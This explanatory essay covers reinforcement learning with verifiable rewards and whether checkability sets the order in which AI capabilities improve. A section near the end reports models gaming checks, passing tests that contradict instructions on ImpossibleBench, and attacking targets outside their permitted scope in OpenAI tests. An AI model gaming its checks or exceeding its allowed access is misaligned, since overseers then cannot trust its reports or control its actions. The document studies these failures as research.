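# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the order in which AI capabilities arrive

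## How training on verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model tries a task several times, a program checks each result, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The standard tasks are mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test suites. Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers have used RLVR to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

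Reasoning models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at open-ended work, where quality is a matter of judgement. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the speed of improvement at a task depends mostly on how easily its results can be checked. Others expect skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks, or give more weight to what models learn from text before this training and to where developers spend their money. The disagreement matters in practice because computer hacking, biological and chemical weapons work, persuasion and alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what they should) differ greatly in how easily anyone can check the results.

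### Base models and reward models

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised edition September 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and some stray calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

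Further training makes that difference. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers, which works well until the quality in question is something like tact, where nobody can write down the one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If *r* is that number, the training fits it so that

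$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring answer. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, so a language model optimised against it for long enough drifts into answers that score well without being good. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the reasoning model R1, encountered this problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained a reward model for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, but used preference-based rewards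 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. For mathematics, code and logic it used no neural reward model, and one training run against programmed checks lasted 10,400 steps. The runs differed in other ways and were not designed as a comparison, but they give some idea of how much longer a developer can train with a reward that is hard to fool.

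### Putting a verifier in place of the reward model

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program called the verifier. In Lambert's comparison, scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires judging its clarity and completeness, while a few lines of code can score an answer to "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" by extracting the final number and comparing it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function on known cases, such as checking that input 10 gives 55. Both programs check only the result, not how the model reached it.

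The name dates from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which made the method one stage in training a general-purpose model. Other groups had already trained language models on the correctness of their answers in 2022 and 2023. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But a verifier does not always need the true answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and a short program can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without a stored solution. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds its training data on this distinction, pairing each question with a verifier instead of the reference answer used in older datasets.

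In its original form, RLVR searches for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer that the model generates, and *v* is the verifier's score, which is a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the model for drifting away from π<sub>ref</sub>, the model as it stood before this stage, and the constant β sets the strength of this penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under π<sub>ref</sub>, averaged over answers from the new model. Identical models have a divergence of zero.

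The 2024 experiment was tiny by present standards. Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their model with 8 billion parameters (weights) rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%, with little left to gain. Models that drifted further from their starting point usually scored worse on average across all tests, even as they earned their rewards, so a sound verifier does not by itself protect skills it doesn't test. Many later developers still dropped the penalty on drift. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to verifiers proving harder to exploit than reward models. DeepSeek kept the penalty in R1, with β at 0.001.

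### One training step, with numbers

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO decides how much credit each attempt deserves by comparing its score with an expected score, because success on an easy problem is less informative than success on a hard one. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. Instead of training this network, GRPO uses the average score of several attempts at the same question, which saves considerable memory and computation.

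Suppose the model attempts one problem eight times and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then receives an advantage, its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The procedure then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. The advantages add up to zero, so the total push towards the correct attempts equals the total push away from the wrong ones.

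GRPO limits the size of each update so that one lucky group of attempts doesn't change the model too much. It calculates the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Once that ratio has moved outside a set band in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no further gain. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. For R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 in total. Over the full run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches, although the reward covered only the correctness of the final answer and the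 format of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and did less well at writing and open-domain questions, which this training had left out.

Rare successes weigh heavily in this scheme. With a pass rate of *p*, a correct attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a wrong one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A single success among eight attempts gets +2.65. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Lambert describes the objection that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the influence of problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. But without the division, a hard problem with one success in the group has less influence, and it may be the one most worth learning from.

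When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, and about 15% in a group of sixteen. Developers screen problems before training by having the starting model attempt each one, perhaps 16 times, and many keep only those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

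This requirement applies to the current model, which may have changed since the run began. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses what happens when the training set mixes problems of many difficulties. The easier problems become learnable first, and progress on them makes slightly harder ones learnable. Training advances steadily if the difficulties form a smooth range, but a large gap causes a long plateau, sometimes followed by a jump. The supporting experiments used synthetic tasks, so it is less certain how well the account fits the largest models. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR adds new ability or mostly brings out what the base model could already do occasionally.

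### What makes a task verifiable

The mechanics above put several demands on a verifier. It has to run hundreds of times per step, for thousands of steps, and its errors feed straight into the weights. The AI researcher Jason Wei turned demands of this kind into a definition in a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which lists five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
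- fast checking: a check takes a few seconds
- checking at scale: many checks can run at once
- low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by quality

Most pass/fail tests don't give a graded score, but Wei notes that averaging their results over many examples does. The "law" in the title is Wei's further claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and a reader can accept Wei's definition of verifiability without accepting this claim.

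Four tasks show how the properties combine.

| | Competition problem | Software patch | Laboratory protocol | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, a single final answer | Largely; people still argue about design | Yes, the procedure works or it fails | Weak; experts disagree |
| Fast checking | Well under a second | Seconds to minutes | Days or weeks | Years, if the test is the research itself |
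| Checking at scale | Practically unlimited | Good, given enough computers | Limited by benches, staff and materials | Very poor |
| Low noise | Very good | As good as the tests | Fair; sound protocols fail through clumsy handling | Poor |
| Graded reward | Only by averaging attempts | Share of tests passed | Often, for example yield | Only as somebody's rating |

The competition problem is easy to check because someone prepared an answer key in advance, which Wei calls front-loading. Preparing an answer key or a thorough test suite takes effort, but each check afterwards takes almost none. The remaining noise comes from attempts that reach the right number by bad reasoning. If the problem asks for a proof, comparing final answers is not enough, and the verifier has to be something like a proof checker, which tests every step of a proof written in a formal language.

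For a software patch, the reward's accuracy depends on how much of the intended behaviour the tests cover. A patch can pass the tests and still break something they don't check, or be hard to maintain. A correct patch can also fail if the tests require a particular implementation.

Whether a laboratory protocol works is a matter of fact, and the result often comes in degrees, but trials are slow. In a laboratory with fifty benches where each trial takes a week, one training step on the scale of R1-Zero's, with 512 attempts, would take about ten weeks, and 10,400 such steps would take about two thousand years. Simulations or questions about protocols would be much quicker to score, but the model would then be training on the simulation or the questions, and the reward would again be a noisy measure of whether a protocol works.

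The results of a research proposal can take years to arrive and are hard to interpret. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. A good proposal can also fail through bad luck, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether it deserved support. A developer can get a score within seconds by having another model grade the proposal against a written list of criteria, a method known as rubric rewards. But the score only measures how well the proposal meets those criteria, and a proposal can meet them and still produce no useful results.

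The verifiability spectrum ranges from tasks that a program can score easily and reliably to tasks whose results even experts cannot reliably judge. The competition problem is near the first end and the research proposal is near the second. As the protocol shows, the spectrum combines five properties into a single scale, so two tasks can both fall in the middle for different reasons. A task's position can change when someone builds a better check.

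### Agents in simulated environments

Much recent work on RLVR consists of building such checks for agents, models that carry out a task through a long series of actions. *UI-Mate* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an agent that operates desktop software by looking at the screen. The agent trains on prepared virtual machines. When it finishes a task, a program called a verifier inspects the files, settings or databases left behind and returns 1 or 0. A version of GRPO then trains the agent on these scores, discarding groups of attempts that all received the same score. Every verifier has to reject the machine's initial state and accept a known finished state. A flawed verifier could pass both tests, so the developers also test it on a plausible but wrong result, which it must reject, and a legitimate result that differs from the known one, which it must accept.

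Training environments can be faulty. AI models now write many of them, and *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unrepaired AI-written web environments were possible to complete. Agents learned better once the researchers had verified the environments.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) explains that in long tasks, a single reward at the end gives every step the same credit, including useless and mistaken ones. *UI-Mate* partly addresses this by having a teacher model mark the steps that made progress or caused an error, then weighting those steps accordingly in training. Some developers also train a specialist model for each domain and then transfer the specialists' skills to a single model. Lambert reports nine specialists for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

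*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for research and coding, concludes that agents are often limited more by the difficulty of verifying what they did than by their raw ability. In one of its examples, a web research agent can earn full reward for confidently retrieving an outdated fact because the verifier relies on an old stored copy of the web.

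## The view that verifiability sets the order of gains

On this view, reasoning models improve fastest at tasks they can practise. In RLVR, the feedback for practice comes from a verifier, so models should improve early at tasks with a reliable verifier that is easy to run, and lag at tasks without one. Jason Wei stated this idea as a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the 2025 post that also listed the five properties of a verifiable task. The law says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. Wei also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and expected this within a few years for problems with all five properties.

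### Practice and feedback

Wei argues that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step gives clear information about which attempts were better. Wei thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking at a very large scale. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, because a program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others. The system doesn't need to generalize to new problems, which is usually a concern in training, because the training problem is the one developers want solved.

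Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, reached a similar position by comparing AI with earlier computing. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that the best guide to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could write down the rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, a developer sets an objective and training finds the program. The best guide is then whether a model can practise the job, which requires an environment with three features:

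- resettable: the model can start a new attempt
- efficient: it can make a lot of attempts
- rewardable: an automatic process can score each attempt

Wei's list does not cover whether a task can be reset. A model can restart a chess game or rerun a faulty program repeatedly, but a company can negotiate a particular merger only once, no matter how well someone scores the result afterwards.

Karpathy expects mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle to advance quickly, possibly past the best human experts. Creative and strategic work should lag, along with tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Models can improve at these only by imitating people or by generalising from other training, which Karpathy treats as largely a matter of luck. (Karpathy later added that the attention developers give a task in training matters too.)

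Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This support is limited because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to score are less likely to become popular. If researchers mostly measure checkable tasks, solved benchmarks provide little evidence of how fast other tasks have improved, so a fair test has to include both kinds of task.

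### What a checking budget buys

The price of a check can vary enormously. Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on scoring attempts. The prices here are illustrative, and the last two columns use figures from DeepSeek's work on R1, where DeepSeek scored 512 attempts per training step and one run lasted 10,400 steps.

| Kind of check | Price | Checks for $100,000 | Training steps for $100,000 | Cost of 10,400 steps |
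|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | $0.0001 | 1 billion | About 1.95 million | About $530 |
| Expert review | $100 | 1,000 | About 2 | About $530 million |
| Laboratory run | $500 | 200 | Less than half of one | About $2.7 billion |

The table leaves out the cost of generating the attempts, which for long answers would be far more than $0.0001 each. A developer using a programmed check therefore runs out of computing power long before running out of money for checks, whereas checks by experts or laboratories limit how much practice the model gets.

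The comparison somewhat understates the value of experts. A reviewer can explain what is wrong with an attempt, which is more useful than a pass or a fail. The developer also doesn't have to pay experts to review every attempt. If an expert can write a problem with an answer key for $100, the same $100,000 could buy 1,000 problems, and a program could then score any number of attempts at them. Experts could also compare answers to train a reward model, though this risks reward hacking. These methods are harder to apply to laboratory work.

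### Checking in training and checking in use

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt added a second reason to expect AI to improve faster on verifiable tasks. He argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that easy checking lets developers train a model on a task and also lets the model check its own work when it later does the task for a user. (SWE stands for software engineering.) An agent building a large program can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat this for days.

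The longer a task is, the more an agent depends on catching its own mistakes. If a job has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 0.004% chance of finishing with no errors. If tests catch nine out of ten errors in time for the agent to fix them, the chance rises to 37%. On a 100-step job, the same tests raise it from 37% to 90%.

Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks in three levels:

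1. software tasks that an AI can check easily and cheaply for itself
2. tasks that developers can readily check in training, but that the AI can't easily check while doing them
3. tasks that are harder to check at all

Greenblatt judges that performance drops much more from level 1 to level 2 than from level 2 to level 3. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* similarly distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem for which the trainer holds the answer key. The competition problem is about as verifiable as a task can be during training, but the model has no answer key during the competition itself. With a formal proof, the model can run the proof checker itself.

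Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from trials with a program that coordinates AI agents over long projects. Two of the trials were software projects that would take between 3 and 30 person-years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to be mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code was low quality, and Greenblatt had to spend an hour or two writing guidance at the start, then later remind the agents of their priorities and push them to keep going.

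The agents did much worse when asked to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that their progress was equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of work by a strong professional. A program could easily score this task too, but the agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt therefore treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension from verifiability.

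Greenblatt estimates the size of the effect using the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. For easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of between one month and several years as of March 2026. That was around 20 times the horizon on the standard tasks of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Greenblatt had earlier expected a factor of about 4. The horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter. These are one researcher's estimates, from a handful of projects that the post mostly doesn't identify. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also mix two causes, since software that is easy to test is often easy to build piece by piece as well.

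### The record in mathematics

Mathematics is the view's clearest success. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take experts weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer within 30 seconds. The answer earns one point or none, so no one has to read the reasoning.

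Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gave the record as 13%, held by GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

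Part of the jump came from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. Earlier models had probably lost marks for correct answers. OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't seem to have helped its models. The company paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the older version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, and GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems.

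Physics problems with definite answers follow the same pattern. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six benchmarks and found that faulty materials and grading had made models look much weaker than they were. On every corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems within four attempts. The paper cautions that these results don't show that models can carry out physics research from start to finish.

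An answer key requires somebody to know the answer already, but a proof checker such as Lean can score attempts at problems nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%. Settling two open conjectures for a few hundred dollars each is remarkable, but the other 66 had an equally good verifier and remained unsolved, which shows that a perfect check doesn't make a problem easy.

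Mathematicians judge proofs on citations and exposition as well as correctness, so these qualities can be compared within a single task. In October, thirty experts graded anonymous solutions to ten problems for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and an academic team's system built on it solved nine. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and they gave a third of the stronger system's responses negative average scores for exposition. As the view predicts, the systems did much better on correctness, which is the easiest to train against, than on the qualities that are a matter of judgement.

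### FrontierScience and open-ended research

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark from December 2025, tests both kinds of question in physics, chemistry and biology. The Olympiad track has 100 public questions by former medallists and coaches, each with a short answer such as a number or a formula. The Research track has 60 public questions by working scientists, each a piece of a research problem that should take at least three to five hours. A typical Research question gives the steps for making an electrically conducting plastic and asks for an analysis of why they work.

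A Research question can't be graded against a single answer, so its author also writes a 10-point rubric, with items such as correctly explaining why a traditional method gives chemists little control. The model GPT-5 grades each answer with the rubric, and an answer needs at least 7 points to count as a success. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 12% and under 1%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the Olympiad score rose by 65 percentage points and the Research score by about 25.

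The Research scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, iClarified's *Meta Introduces 'Muse Spark' Next-Gen AI With Contemplating Mode* (2026) reported 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark and 36.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a difference of one question out of 60. By August, *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the technical report on a model built for long professional tasks, reported 55.0% for the model alone and 63.3% for a team of agents.

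The gap has narrowed but hasn't closed. Even the agent team's score is below what GPT-5.2 got on the Olympiad track eight months earlier, and models have kept improving at olympiad questions since. *ScienceArena* (2026), which uses real competition papers, found that GPT-5.5 averaged about 93% on four olympiads held in 2026. If that is a fair guide to the Olympiad track, the gap has shrunk from 52 points to between 30 and 40, so progress seems to be delayed rather than blocked.

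FrontierScience is imperfect evidence that verifiability causes the delay. The Research questions are longer and may simply be harder. FrontierScience also discarded or rewrote questions in both tracks that OpenAI's models answered well, so the starting levels partly reflect this selection. Wang and colleagues expect rubric scores to be noisier. The newer scores may also overstate the models' abilities, because OpenAI has published the questions and Apodex was built to search and run code, while GPT-5.2 had no web access.

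Results on other tests of open-ended scientific work are mixed. *DISCERN* (2026) grades how AI agents handle evidence and analyse data. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on handling challenges (91 against 79), but slightly lower on analytical correctness (77 against 79) and on matching its confidence to its results (72 against 77). By comparison, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 mathematics, up from Sol's 83.0%. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests how well models draw conclusions from medical evidence, scoring how many of their claims are right and how many of the right claims they include. The best combined score was 0.411 out of 1 in September 2026, up from 0.337 when the benchmark came out.

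A low score can also mean that nobody has trained a model for the subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on the materials research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026). A much smaller open model improved from 36.7% to 55.4% after extra training in the field.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A critic of the view can accept these scores and still doubt what they measure, because a model trained against a check gets better at passing the check, which may not be what anybody wanted. METR has twice compared automatic tests with the standards of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to merge as it stood. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would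 Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI solutions to a widely used set of software problems, and they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. These agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after comments.

The same thing happens in science. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) has agents carry out whole scientific workflows and records both partial credit and full completion. In one field, average partial scores reached 88.1, while no system fully completed more than 9% of the tasks. A developer who used partial credit as the reward would think the skill was nearly finished, even though a scientist would still have to redo or repair the work.

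Some models go further and cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, but it also stops an agent from using them to find its own mistakes, which Greenblatt considers so valuable.

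Cheating rates can fall sharply between models, though. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something outside their permitted target. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Attacking the wrong target is a different kind of cheating from editing a test, so these rates can't be compared with the 76% to show a trend.

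Holders of the view can cite the METR results as support. Models are better at making code work, which tests check, than at making it readable and suited to the project, which maintainers also care about. But this supports only a narrower claim, that the checkable part of software work comes early, and that part may be much less than the whole job. Greenblatt's trials, with months of working features but poor code, also fit the narrower claim.

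### Building better checks

The usual reply to the objection is that developers can improve the checks. *Apodex 1.1* describes how this works for code. When a task comes from a real change to a project, some tests must fail before the change and pass after it. Others must pass both times, to catch solutions that break something else. An invented task has no real change to compare with, so the developers also try to earn the reward without doing the work. If an attempt succeeds when they run it, they treat the verifier as broken. They keep the scoring separate from the agent so that the agent can't edit its verifier.

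A related method makes office work checkable. Developers first define the facts of an imaginary business, then scatter them across folders, old versions and conflicting files. The agent must reconstruct the facts and produce a document. Because the developers started from the answer, code can check the figures, even though recovering them from the files is hard. Their collection covers 318 occupations. The checks still cover only what can be derived from the files, and a report can have every figure right and give bad advice.

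Developers can write rubrics for some of what remains, as OpenAI did for FrontierScience. They can also ask for quality directly. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a software benchmark, it told the model to write "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, close to Claude Fable 5's 53.5%. Its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 47.5%, was much smaller than the gain in mathematics.

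If this reply is right, the view is harder to test, because a supporter can explain any unexpected improvement by saying that someone must have built a good check for the task. Verifiability predicts an order only if someone ranks the tasks in advance by the cost and reliability of the checks that exist or that developers could plausibly build soon.

### The predicted order

Ranked this way, mathematics and code come first. Programs can check both cheaply, and a model can often run the checks itself.

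Hacking and research to make AI systems more capable come next. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails in a way that a program can detect, but somebody has to build realistic targets. Capabilities research produces clear numbers, such as a model's speed or benchmark score, but a single experiment can require many expensive chips. Greenblatt counts only some of this research as easy to check, including writing efficient code for a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing different prompts against a cheap benchmark. Deciding which expensive experiments to run takes judgement. Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and estimated in early 2026 that AI was at least several years from matching the judgement of the best human researchers.

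Biological work comes later because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. Conceptual alignment research, which tries to work out what would make advanced AI safe, also comes later because it often has no experiment to settle a disagreement. Faster laboratories or accurate simulations would bring gains in biology sooner. For the same to happen in conceptual alignment research, someone would first have to find a check that experts trust.

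## The view that gains spread to open-ended tasks

On this view, mathematics and code are only temporarily ahead of open-ended work, which can catch up in two ways. One is transfer, or improvement on tasks outside the training set. A model that learns to check its steps and abandon a bad approach in mathematics might do the same when it writes a medical explanation or a research plan. The other is a new kind of reward. If developers can score explanations and plans well enough, models can practise them directly.

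Either claim could be true without the other. The best scores on FrontierScience's Research track rose from 25% to 63% in eight months, which is consistent with both claims and with a general improvement in the underlying models. Distinguishing between these explanations requires controlled experiments, which researchers have run mostly on small models.

### Transfer from mathematics to conversation

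A model trained by RLVR usually differs from one trained on human preferences in both its prompts and its reward, so comparing the two models can't show which difference mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 prompts, the same algorithm and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many (mostly scientific) subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was given no reference answer.

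The table gives results on three tests. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's replies to everyday requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is adjusted for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
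| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The MATH500 scores count against the view that verifiability sets the order in which capabilities arrive. Training on chat requests with a reward model came within 0.6 points of training on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The gain came mostly from fewer reasoning errors and very little from tidier formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture some of what makes an answer correct. Most of the gain therefore didn't require an exact verifier, though one still helped with the hardest problems. On three years of the AIME competition, the base model averaged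 7.7%, the model trained on chat requests 11.7%, and the model trained on mathematics with a verifier 14.3%.

The AlpacaEval scores fit poorly with the claim about transfer. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the win rate by about 26 points, but training on chat with a reward model raised it by 57. More verifiable questions don't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, reached only 30.3.

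Even the 26 points probably overstate the transfer, because a base model also has to learn to answer requests. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, a quarter of the base model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training it on chat with a reward model raised the rate to 35.1.

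These results come from small models that answered in a single turn, without a long reasoning phase. Each run used about 61,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's 10,400-step run used more than 5 million. Longer training might teach habits that transfer better. The size of the conversational gains also depends on the judge. The win rates above are based on Qwen2-72B-Instruct's judgments. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same replies, the win rate fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the mathematics run and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the chat run, but the runs ranked in the same order. The ranking also held for a base model with 8 billion parameters.

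A developer can use both rewards. Among the 4-billion-parameter runs, training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, and an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.8.

Skills transfer more easily between subjects that both have checkable answers, but the amount varies a lot between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links). Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH500, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 9. The Qwen model had seen far more mathematics in pretraining. Eight puzzles are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics, so the training probably drew out ability it already had.

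Training on mathematics can also make a model slightly worse at something else. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLVR on grade-school mathematics problems raised average accuracy on MATH500 from 42.5% to 46.8%, but lowered the model's score for staying in character during role-play from 3.19 to 3.06. The researchers attribute the drop to training favouring whichever style of reasoning most often gets the answer right, while other styles fade. They then trained the model to solve the same kind of problem while playing various characters, and the role-play score rose to 3.41, although the verifier still scored only the mathematics. Transfer therefore depends partly on how varied the training prompts are, which developers can easily change.

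### Rubric rewards

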